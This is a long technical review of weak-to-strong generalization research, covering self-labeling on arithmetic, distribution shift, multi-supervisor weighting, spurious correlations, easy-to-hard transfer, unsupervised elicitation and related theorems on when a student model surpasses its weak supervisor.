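1. Train the model on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits.
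2. Have it answer 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers.
3. Continue training on the correct sums and these new answers together.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct answer for any sum longer than 16 digits. The method requires that the model can solve most problems slightly longer than those it has trained on. Writing the last digit first makes this easier, because each digit of the answer then depends only on two input digits and a carry from the previous step.

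The model did not usually correct errors in its labels. Its accuracy at the next length was generally slightly below that of the labels it had just trained on. It made progress by applying the same rule to longer numbers. Because the first 2 million labels were correct, the experiment shows that a model can extend a rule using its own answers, but does not show that it can learn the rule from flawed labels.

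Addition in the usual order was harder. The model started from 10 digits, and its performance collapsed within ten rounds. Its wrong answers often left out digits, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, the model was still more than 98% accurate at 70 digits after 60 rounds.

Multiplication needed a stronger filter, even though the model wrote out its intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the copies averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. The copies tended to fail on different problems, so the filter removed most of their errors. It probably also favored easier problems, because the copies would agree on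 those more often. With both filters, the model progressed from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication with almost perfect accuracy.

On another task, finding the shortest path through a maze, a unanimous vote of three models worked about as well as a program that checked whether each path was valid.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reports similar progress when problem length doubles at each stage. On the synthetic tasks it used, ordinary training generalizes only to problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

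### How errors accumulate

Errors in one round lower the quality of the labels for the next, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. If accuracy fell by 2% of its previous value in every round, it would drop from 100% to 55% after 30 rounds.

One experiment tested how many errors the model could tolerate by adding wrong answers to its training data for reversed addition and continuing for five more rounds of training. Performance held up until the share of errors passed a threshold, then collapsed. Errors like the model's own, such as dropping a digit or being off by one, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. This matches what Burns and colleagues found with pretrained students, although this model was trained from scratch.

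The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. But with further training, it also became more likely to repeat the wrong answers it had seen, while still solving other problems of the same length. It apparently memorized the mistakes as exceptions to the rule.

### Building labels from easier problems

A model can produce better labels for a hard problem by solving it in parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained small transformers from scratch. To label 1133 + 2244, for example, the model solves 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and the method joins the answers to give 3377. A model that started with numbers of three to seven digits reached 23 digits in eight rounds. When the model had to answer the long sums directly, it made little or no progress. Lee and colleagues had succeeded with direct answers, but they started from longer numbers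 and added only one digit per round, while Shin and colleagues added two.

Joining answers can introduce new errors. For 1160 + 2245, the parts give 33 and 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. Without a filter for these cases, performance improved at first and then declined. With the filter, the model kept improving and could solve sums with a carry between the two parts, although the filter had removed all such sums from its new training data. It had probably learned how carrying works from sums where the carry stayed within one part.

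This did not work in another experiment, where the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The labels were built from the longest runs in shorter strings. If a run continues across the join between shorter strings, the combined label is too short, and a filter that removes these cases also removes the examples of longer runs. The model's accuracy was close to zero when the longest run was three symbols longer than any run in the shorter strings.

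The starting model also has to be reliable. Shin and colleagues tested this with routes through a series of connected rooms. A model that was right 99.4% of the time on single rooms ended with 80.9% average accuracy on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended with 19.4%. If errors in different rooms are independent, joining 13 single-room routes produces a fully correct route 92% of the time (0.994¹³) for the first model and 5% of the time (0.799¹³) for the second.

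### From arithmetic to open-ended skills

These experiments show that networks can learn a concept from flawed data and make fewer errors than the data contain, even without relevant pretraining. But the conditions were favorable. Addition has one correct answer, and a researcher can make a sum harder by adding a digit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure difficulty so precisely in most real tasks. Their method also needs new problems at each level of difficulty, which the researchers provided.

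Each new level also has to be within the model's ability. Lee and colleagues could not extend multiplication when the model gave only the final answer, but succeeded when it wrote out the steps. For an open-ended skill such as judging a research plan, it is often unclear what the steps would be or whether judging each part correctly would lead to a correct judgment of the whole.

Shin and colleagues applied their method to two tasks that were more realistic: writing short command-line programs and answering questions that combine several facts. Labels built from answers to the parts of each problem were again more accurate than the model's direct answers, and training on them worked better. But wrong answers to the parts limited the gains, and the programming model improved less on commands that had not appeared in its combined training examples. The tasks also came with a suitable way to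 divide them into parts.

Lee and colleagues repeated the reversed addition experiment with pretrained Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. These models reached longer numbers in fewer rounds than the small model trained from scratch, but they were also much larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

These setups probably differ most from open-ended skills in their errors. Random flips and invented beliefs are independent by design, and even weak chess players blunder in different ways. People who judge work beyond their understanding are more likely to make the same mistakes, because they rely on similar cues, such as confident writing.

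## Tests on cases the weak labels do not cover

Suppose a student learns to judge Tarn moves from labels for the left half of the board, and the test uses only the right half. In the Go-like version of the game, a student that has connected the labels with linking and cutting should still do well. In the version with random cell values, labels for the left half contain no information about the right, so the student will be at chance however accurate its labels were. When the labels don't cover a test case, the student has to rely on what it already represents, or on a rule that extends to new cases, as addition does to longer numbers.

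A gap between training and test can expose a missing skill. The test inputs may be new, such as scans from another hospital, or harder, such as chess puzzles that the supervisor cannot solve. The inputs may also be familiar, but the training data fit more than one concept and the student learns the wrong one.

### New inputs

Training a student model in one subject sometimes improves it in another. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student only on mathematics, with a smaller expert model as its teacher. The student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, above the expert's 51.8%. A modified training method brought it to 56.5%. Mathematics problems contain little of the chemistry and biology in that test, so the training probably improved how the student used knowledge it already had.

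The situation is worse when the inputs are also new to the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. In the paper's experiments, the supervisor learns from correct labels on one kind of data, then labels another kind for the student. The student is tested on this second kind, so the weak labels cover the test cases even though the supervisor's training did not.

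The researchers first repeated the 2023 image experiment, with AlexNet supervising a linear classifier on DINO's frozen features. They then used photographs distorted in 19 ways, including blur and noise. Averaged over two setups, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 distortions. With a ready-made AlexNet, the student did worse than its supervisor on six. With versions of AlexNet whose last layer the researchers had retrained, PGR was negative on 14. The table gives some results for the ready-made AlexNet and DINO ResNet-50.

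| Distortion | Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 0.74 |
| Saturated color | 45.7% | 59.7% | 0.44 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 0.10 |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.3% | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 40.1% | −0.01 |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −0.09 |

The students fell only slightly below their supervisors, by less than two percentage points even on glass blur. More importantly, they recovered almost none of the gap on badly distorted images, although the ceilings show that a linear classifier on the same features could do far better. The concept was latent in the features, but training on the weak labels did not bring it out. Poor performance after a shift therefore does not by itself show that a skill is missing.

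AlexNet probably put many different noisy images into the same few wrong categories, and the student learned to do the same. If AlexNet had spread its errors evenly over the other 999 categories, the right label would have been about 50 times as common as any particular wrong one, and a student with enough images could have learned the right label.

### Choosing among several supervisors

Jeon and colleagues propose a method called RAVEN, which uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one:

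1. Train three supervisors from different random starting points.
2. Train the student on only the examples where all three agree.
3. Train it on all the examples, using a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as the label. After each update to the student, adjust the weights as well.

For a given student, the training penalty is

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃

where the weights w add up to 1 and each C measures how badly the student's predictions match one supervisor's. Reducing the penalty moves weight toward the supervisor that the student already agrees with most. Step 2 gives the student a reasonable starting point, so that its random initial predictions do not decide which supervisor it follows.

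The table shows accuracy on new kinds of data. The image students use DINO ViT-B/8. The text students are Llama-3.1-8B for reviews and Meditron-70B, a medical language model, for exam questions.

| New data | Supervisor | Plain training | Three supervisors, equal weights | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
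| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Reviews by new reviewers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| US medical exam, after an Indian one | 25.7% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 36.4% |

Jeon and colleagues describe the result on images as a 55% improvement over the best alternative. This is a relative increase in PGR, from 0.10 to 0.16, and amounts to about two percentage points of accuracy. Averaging three supervisors with equal weights alone raised PGR from 0.02 to 0.10, presumably because some of their errors were independent. RAVEN helped much more with reviews, but it helped little in the worst cases. On photographs with Gaussian noise, it raised the student's accuracy from 3.9% to 4.9%, against a ceiling of 40.1%.

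The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though the method had no correct labels for comparison. To explain this, Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' average prediction resembles the best supervisor's. If two of the three supervisors made the same mistake, the student could learn it first and then give those two more weight.

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that no method can avoid this kind of risk using unlabeled data alone. In their example, every input has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v. The correct answer is either 0.5u + v or −0.5u − v.

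In the first case, a student trained on the first supervisor's predictions has an average squared error of 4.25, compared with 3.25 for the supervisor. In the second, the student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25. The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained student are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether training helped. We can tell with correct labels, and the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student's representation. The proof covers students that learn linearly, such as a linear classifier on frozen features, but does not extend to finetuning a whole network.

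### Misleading backgrounds

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds for most training examples but not in general. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this, most pictures of waterbirds show water in the background and most pictures of land birds show land. A model can do well on these by using the background, but it will fail on pictures where the bird and background don't match.

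Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, work out how the size of this minority affects the student. Let *a* be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, *b* its share of the weakly labeled data and *t* its share of the test. If the student has plenty of weak labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from its supervisor, its gain is proportional to

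k + M[(t − a)² − (b − a)²]

Here k is the number of background features in the supervisor's representation, and M measures how far apart the two groups are on those features.

When *a* and *b* are equal, the subtracted term is zero and the student always improves on its supervisor. But if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the weakly labeled data and half of the test, the gain is proportional to k − 0.08M. The student then does worse than its supervisor when M is more than 12.5 times k, and adding more weak labels does not help.

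This student cannot reproduce how the supervisor responds to each background, so it learns the supervisor's average behavior over the backgrounds in the weakly labeled data. The supervisor's estimates are most precise near the average of its own training data, so the student does best when the weakly labeled data has the same average.

If a supervisor learned from biased data, training the student on more balanced data can reduce the student's gain. Liu and colleagues found this on four image datasets, using linear classifiers on frozen pretrained networks. When the supervisor's training data were highly imbalanced, students gained most from weakly labeled data with a similar imbalance. Students did better with more minority examples if the supervisor had trained on balanced data.

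Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor is biased and the student data is balanced, the selection removes more of the minority examples, bringing the mix closer to the supervisor's training data. Accuracy on the worst-affected group still rose, with an average relative gain of 21% on Waterbirds. The student evidently applied some of what it learned from typical pictures to unusual ones.

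The theory assumes that both models' features are good enough to express the correct answer, so its failures, like those on distorted photographs, occur in students that can represent the target concept.

### Harder problems

People may be able to label easy cases correctly even when they cannot judge hard ones. Burns and colleagues simulated this situation in chess by finetuning models on correct answers to easy puzzles and testing them on hard ones. The labels contained no errors, so any failure on the hard puzzles had to come from the difference in difficulty.

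The puzzles had Elo ratings based on how well people solved them. The researchers finetuned models on puzzles rated up to a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. On average over all test puzzles, the finetuned models beat the zero-shot baseline, and they often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

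Early results on language tasks looked better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) used questions from third-grade science to college-level subjects. Models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In mathematics, however, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models trained to write solutions had trouble generalizing both from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy.

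Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, split each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, then finetuned models on one level at a time. Improvements were mostly limited to levels near the training level. When the training and test levels were further apart, accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot baseline.

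Kordi and colleagues give two main reasons why their results differ from earlier work. They used ten difficulty levels instead of two or three, and they measured difficulty for models, which had little relation to human measures such as school grade. Questions that people find hard may include many that are easy for a model.

Two other differences could matter as much. The 2024 study on question answering compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared models before and after finetuning. Both results can be true if training on hard questions also achieves little. This seems to be the case on ARC, a set of science questions, where Kordi and colleagues found that training on any one level barely improved results on any other. Their training sets were also small. On four of the six benchmarks, a level contained fewer than 135 questions, which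 may be too few to improve a model already trained to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning has produced much larger gains. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial word problems that require up to five steps of arithmetic, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Steps in the problem | Before training | After training on 1 to 5 steps |
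|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 90% |
| 6 | 16% | 87% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 27% |

Supervised finetuning on worked solutions was less reliable than reinforcement learning. On two of the three kinds of problem that Mordig and colleagues used, it could reduce accuracy on harder problems to below the zero-shot baseline. Similarly, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning builds on solutions that the model finds itself, which may be why it generalizes better than training on solutions written by others.

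Training on hard problems can even lower a model's accuracy. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a benchmark with five levels of mathematics problems. The model solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, but 24.9% after training on all five. A model that almost never solves a problem gets very little useful feedback from it.

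The kind of difficulty also matters. A ten-step word problem uses the same operations as a five-step one, so a model that can do each step mainly has to do more of them. But a chess puzzle rated above 2000 may depend on an idea that no easy puzzle contains. If the model did not learn that idea in pretraining, training on easy puzzles cannot elicit it.

None of these experiments used a weak supervisor's labels on the hard problems. Adding such labels would cover the missing cases, but a supervisor is likely to make most of its mistakes there, so a student could learn to answer hard problems incorrectly.

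### Concepts the model does not favor

A student may know the target concept and still learn a different one that is more prominent in its representations. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how easily this happens. Most of their methods used no labels and searched for judgments consistent with each other. In another, they trained a linear probe on an easy task, recognizing correct statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to harder tasks. They did not test weak-to-strong training itself.

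In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers chose one of the solutions at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Agreement was apparently the most salient of these features to the model.

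Another experiment used public statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, the methods mostly identified it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were true, nearly all the methods still followed political leaning more closely than truth, including the easy-to-hard probe, even though it had learned from labels about truth.

The same kind of probe, trained only on number comparisons, did surprisingly well at recognizing malicious computer commands. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method did better than 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. The 70-billion-parameter model must therefore represent something that connects true statements about numbers with correct judgments about code. On the 8-billion-parameter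 model, the probe ranked the safe sequence higher only 67% of the time.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do, which have no agreed correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. That share would be about 50% if the scores on both were equally spread out. It was below 60% for every method they tested, including some that were good at judging the mathematics. Combining label-free methods with easy-to-hard training helped in some experiments but did not solve these problems reliably.

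Such a method also can't discover a preference that has no basis in the model. The test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that favored poems about the sun was an extreme case, which the researchers designed to be impossible. Their method looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. Many sets of labels meet that criterion, and the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so nothing leads the method to the intended set.

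The same method worked very well when the model already favored the right concept. On questions about common misconceptions, it reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on correct labels. In judging whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, it reached about 80%, compared with 60% for people.

Weak labels could fix the poem problem fairly easily. If a supervisor picks the poem about the sun 70% of the time and errs at random, about 70 out of 100 labels would agree with the sun rule, while about 50, give or take five, would agree with an unrelated rule. A student that considered the sun rule would then have good evidence for it.

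### Elicitation and other explanations

If weak labels mainly select a concept that the student already represents, we should expect many of these failures. When the labels fit both truth and political leaning, the student will tend to learn whichever is more salient. Without labels, nothing leads it to pick the sun. A probe still outputs a score when the model has no answer to elicit. Training on easy chess puzzles can improve performance on hard ones only to the extent that both use abilities the model already has.

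But a student that learned everything from its labels could fail in similar ways. If two rules fit the labels equally well, a network trained from scratch will also usually learn whichever rule is easier to learn. A student that follows the wrong rule therefore shows that the training was ambiguous, but not whether the student had learned either rule beforehand.

The student may also lack the relevant facts. A small language model may not have the facts needed to judge whether a politician's claim about a budget is accurate, but it can usually identify which party the claim favors. The student would then follow political leaning as much because it lacks those facts as because leaning is salient. Poor performance by a probe trained on correct labels for the same statements would support this explanation.

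In other cases, the training itself lowers the model's performance. If a model scores below its zero-shot baseline on hard problems after training, it could solve some of them before, so it had part of the skill and either lost it or stopped using it. Training on bad labels can also keep a model from showing a skill it has, as happened with the distorted photographs.

Training on correct labels for the new cases, with an untrained copy of the network for comparison, would help distinguish these possibilities. The ceilings for distorted photographs come from a partial version of this test and suggest that the network already had the concept. For the hardest chess puzzles, a similar test would need to measure how many correct answers the model needs before it beats its zero-shot baseline.

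## Proofs that a student without prior knowledge fails

When a large model fails, it is often unclear whether it lacked a concept or only failed to use it. A mathematical model removes this doubt because the researcher specifies exactly what the student knows before training. Several theorems guarantee a gain, or at least efficient learning, for a student with suitable knowledge. They give no such guarantee for a student without it, but they don't prove that this student fails. Only one of the results below proves that a student with no prior knowledge must fail, and that student also fails when trained on correct labels.

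### What disagreement guarantees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that keeps its features fixed and learns only how to combine them. If some combination gives exactly the correct answers, they prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Error is the average squared difference from the correct answers. Disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's after training. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's bound for image classifiers is a later version of this result.

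The proof represents every way of scoring Tarn moves as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The scores that the student can produce from its features form a flat surface. The supervisor's scores are a point above this surface, and training takes the student to the nearest point on it, which is directly below.

If the correct scores are also on the table, then the supervisor, the student and the correct scores form a right triangle. Suppose the supervisor is 4 units above the table and 3 units to the side of the correct scores. Its squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, the disagreement is 4² = 16 and the student's squared error is 3² = 9. The student's error leaves out the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features cannot express.

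The theorem also covers a table with edges, as long as the surface is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it stays on it. A student that ends up at an edge can improve on its teacher by more than the disagreement between them.

If we move the truth 4 units above the table, the student's features can no longer express it. The supervisor is now 3 units from the truth, with a squared error of 9, while the student's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The weak labels, the student and the disagreement are the same as before, but the disagreement now measures how much larger the student's error is than the supervisor's. Li and Cai's example in the previous section has the same structure.

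For such cases, Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker bound with an extra term proportional to √ε, where ε is the lowest error the student's features allow. This term is large even when the features are good. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so ignoring constants, the disagreement has to exceed roughly 0.1 before the bound guarantees any gain. If a skill is entirely absent from the features, ε is large and the bound does not guarantee any gain.

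In their experiments, they pretrained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on artificial tasks and used the smaller one to supervise the larger. With 2,000 examples for each of ten pretraining tasks, the student's accuracy exceeded its supervisor's by almost exactly the amount the two disagreed. With 250 examples for each of five tasks, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, and its accuracy fell below its supervisor's by about the size of their disagreement. With too little pretraining, the larger network was not really the stronger model, and the same may be true of the earliest checkpoints discussed above.

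The theory matched real data fairly well. The student was a pretrained model of molecules, and the task in one dataset was to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Subtracting the disagreement from the supervisor's error gave a figure 0.04 to 0.17 below the student's actual error, which ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, so the student's features evidently could not express the target perfectly. Even so, the supervisor with the lowest figure produced the most accurate student.

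### Mixtures of concepts the student already has

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, start from complete concepts rather than features. Their untrained student answers questions using a weighted mix of rules, one of which is the target. The supervisor follows the target rule, but with distortion or random noise.

One of their examples is teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. When they asked the supervisor, Falcon-7B, who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate speech that John Wayne did. The actor was Paul Newman. A student that copies this label learns the factual error along with the style.

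Somerstep and colleagues prove that if nothing holds the student near its starting point, its expected error after plain finetuning is at least as large as the error caused by the supervisor's distortion. Random noise in the labels is less harmful because it averages out with enough of them. This result agrees with Charikar and colleagues' theorem, because the student here can express any linear rule, including the supervisor's distorted one, and so need not disagree with its supervisor.

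Finetuning usually keeps a model fairly close to where it started, so the student ends up between its original answers and the supervisor's. Somerstep and colleagues point out that a blend of two biased rules will not generally be correct, but it can be better than either. Suppose the target rule is (1, 0, 0), the student starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the supervisor is at (0.8, 0, 0.6). The student's squared distance from the target is 0.5 and the supervisor's is 0.4. Halfway between them, at (0.65, 0.25, 0.3), the squared distance is 0.275. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect student but allows one that outperforms its supervisor.

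Their remedy is to have the student rewrite the labels:

1. Put some weakly labeled examples in the student's prompt.
2. Have the student answer the remaining training questions in the same way.
3. Finetune the student on its own answers.

With this method, GPT-3.5 gave Paul Newman as its answer, still in pirate speech. The examples only have to indicate which rule to use. Every new answer then comes from a rule the student already has, so the supervisor's distortion does not carry over.

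The theorem for this method bounds the error from choosing the wrong rule by a sum of terms of the form

(weight of a wrong rule / weight of the target rule) × e<sup>−nρ</sup>

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, and ρ is larger when the supervisor is closer to the target rule. A rare concept doesn't require many more examples than a common one. If the supervisor's overlap with the target is 0.8 and the noise variance is 1, ρ is about 0.018, and reducing the target's starting weight from 1% to one in a million requires only about 520 more examples. If the weight is zero, no number of examples is enough, because the student can't answer using a rule it lacks.

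In practice, rewriting the labels preserved much more of the student's knowledge. Llama-2-7B supervised GPT-4o-mini on the pirate task, and GPT-4o then rated the students out of 10 on 100 questions about common misconceptions.

| Method | Accuracy of content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten labels | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.9 | 2.4 |

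On mathematics problems, plain finetuning often made GPT-3.5 worse than before training, while finetuning on rewritten labels improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either. These models could surely already imitate a pirate and do some mathematics, so the experiments support using the method to elicit existing abilities but do not test whether it works when the student lacks the concept.

### A concept with one hidden direction

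Yao and colleagues, who ran the checkpoint experiments, prove that a student with no prior knowledge fails. In their model, an input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and the correct label is

f(v\*·x)

where v\* is a hidden direction and v\*·x is the input's component along it. The supervisor uses the same function *f* with a somewhat wrong direction. The student also knows *f*, so it only has to find the direction.

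The correlation between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

How hard the direction is to find depends on *f*. When the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, *f* can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent of *f* is the lowest degree above zero in this sum.

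- z³ has exponent 1, because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z and so contains a linear trend.
- z² has exponent 2.
- z³ − 3z has exponent 3, because it has neither a linear nor a quadratic trend.

Yao and colleagues assume an exponent of at least 3. This resembles the version of Tarn with three secret cells.

When the exponent is high, a student that starts with little correlation with v\* improves very slowly. With f(z) = z³ − 3z and no favored direction in the inputs, the average loss on correct labels is 6(1 − m³), where *m* is the student's correlation with v\*. The slope of this loss is proportional to m². In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with v\*, where the slope is 2,500 times smaller than at a correlation of 0.5. Each training example also adds noise in all 10,000 dimensions, which overwhelms this weak signal.

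Yao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen to show that a randomly initialized student fails. The student sees each example once, and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of *d*. As *d* grows, the student's distance from v\* after training approaches its distance before training, even though every label is correct. A supervisor whose correlation with v\* stays above zero is therefore more accurate than both the student and the strong ceiling.

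Correct labels don't help, so the weak labels are not the cause of this failure. The model also assumes that the supervisor has partial knowledge of v\*. The supervisor must have had more data, a better starting point or a better training method than the student to acquire it. The theorem does not explain why the student could not have the same.

### Pretraining as a better start

Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most. They assume the inputs have extra variance λ along one direction. The student starts from the direction the analysis finds and uses the weak labels only to choose between that direction and its opposite. Pretraining helps here if the most prominent pattern in the unlabeled data is close to the target concept. DINO's pretraining helped similarly, by grouping images before anyone supplied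 category labels.

With α unlabeled examples per dimension, the direction found has a correlation of

√((αλ² − 1) / (αλ² + λ))

with the direction of greatest variance. Yao and colleagues' version has 1 in place of the last λ, so it matches this standard result only when λ is 1. For two examples per dimension, the correlation is 0.58 if λ is 1 and 0.90 if λ is 3. Below about 0.7, the extra variance is too small to detect. Even a perfect estimate helps only if the direction of greatest variance is itself close to v\*.

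The main theorem says that a student starting within a certain angle of v\* will stay there. It relies on an inequality that holds throughout this region:

∇L(w)·(w − v\*) ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖

L is the loss on the weak labels, *w* is the student's direction, and ‖w − v\*‖ is its distance from the true direction v\*. The left side measures how strongly a training step pushes the student toward v\*. On the right, μ reflects how sharply the loss on correct labels curves, and φ is the most that the weak labels can distort the gradient. The inequality guarantees a push toward v\* only while the distance is greater than φ/μ.

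From this they derive a bound on the student's expected squared distance from v\* after T steps, leaving out a term that vanishes as *d* grows:

c × (squared distance at the region's edge) + (1 − c) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

The weight *c* starts at 1 and shrinks with training. The last bracket is the floor that the bound approaches. The first term in that bracket comes from the randomness of individual training steps, where δ sets the step size and G the size of the gradients. The second term comes from the supervisor's errors.

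The guaranteed region is tiny in all three examples that Yao and colleagues work out, with angles of 0.6, 2.7 and 6.1 degrees, though they stress that these are worst-case figures. Only the 0.6-degree example has an information exponent of 3 or more. The proof that a random start fails does not apply to the other two, because the 2.7-degree example has a quadratic trend and the 6.1-degree example has a linear one. Recalculating the 0.6-degree example from the paper's constants gives about 0.3 degrees.

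They also say that simulations show a much wider region of about 50 degrees, but this is the angle they chose to test, not a measured boundary. They set the direction of greatest variance at a correlation of 0.65 with v\*, an angle of 49.5 degrees, and measured the loss there. At all three signal strengths, the supervisor's distortion of the gradient was larger than the pull toward the truth, for example 0.288 against 0.245. The student could still improve, because the distortion need not point directly away from the truth, but these measurements do not guarantee it.

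### The two simulations

Two more simulations trained students in 200 dimensions with f(z) = z³ − 3z. The supervisor's correlation with v\* was 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

In one experiment, Yao and colleagues varied the correlation between v\* and the direction of greatest variance from 0 to 1. The student started from the direction that principal component analysis found in 10,000 unlabeled inputs, then trained for 30 steps on weak labels. It ended closer to v\* than the supervisor was only when the correlation was above a threshold. The student stayed perpendicular to v\* at a correlation of 0 and aligned almost exactly with it at 1.

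In the other, they started students at correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and trained them for 2,000 steps. The student starting at 0.1 never outperformed the supervisor. Those starting at 0.7 or higher improved quickly, leveled off, and then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's accuracy.

The successful students in the longer simulation had an advantage from the start, since a student with a correlation of 0.7 is already closer to v\* than a supervisor with 0.5. The threshold in the shorter simulation may also reflect the students' starting positions more than what they learned in 30 steps. A separate test of learning rates provides a better example, in which a student that started at 0.4 overtook the supervisor.

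### Whether the theorem can show a gain

Yao and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of why pretrained students outperform their supervisors, but their inequality seems to prevent the theorem from showing this. The argument below is an inference from their formulas and does not appear in their paper.

Let D be the supervisor's distance from v\*, and suppose first that the supervisor is inside the region.

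1. A student with exactly the supervisor's parameters reproduces every weak label. Its loss on those labels is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero.
2. At that point, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ μD² − φD. Therefore φ/μ is at least D.
3. The floor of the bound includes 2φ²/μ², so it is at least 2D².
4. The theorem's conditions put the floor below the squared distance at the region's edge. The bound is a weighted average of the two, so it never falls below the floor.

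However long the student trains, the bound is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance from the truth, so it cannot show that the student gets closer to the truth than the supervisor. For example, if the supervisor is 0.05 away (about 2.9 degrees), its squared distance is 0.0025 and the bound is at least 0.005.

If the supervisor is outside the region, the theorem can show that the student finishes closer to v\* than the supervisor. But the student starts inside the region, so it was already closer before it saw any weak labels. The theorem then shows only that the student is still closer after training.

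This does not rule out gains, because the true distance may be well below the bound. The argument also compares distances, while Yao and colleagues define success by the loss on correct labels. The two measures may rank two directions differently when inputs vary more along some directions than others.

### Gains on the way to the supervisor

In this model, any gain over the supervisor disappears if training continues indefinitely, because the student has the same form as the supervisor and can copy it exactly. The student is therefore most accurate if training stops before it does so.

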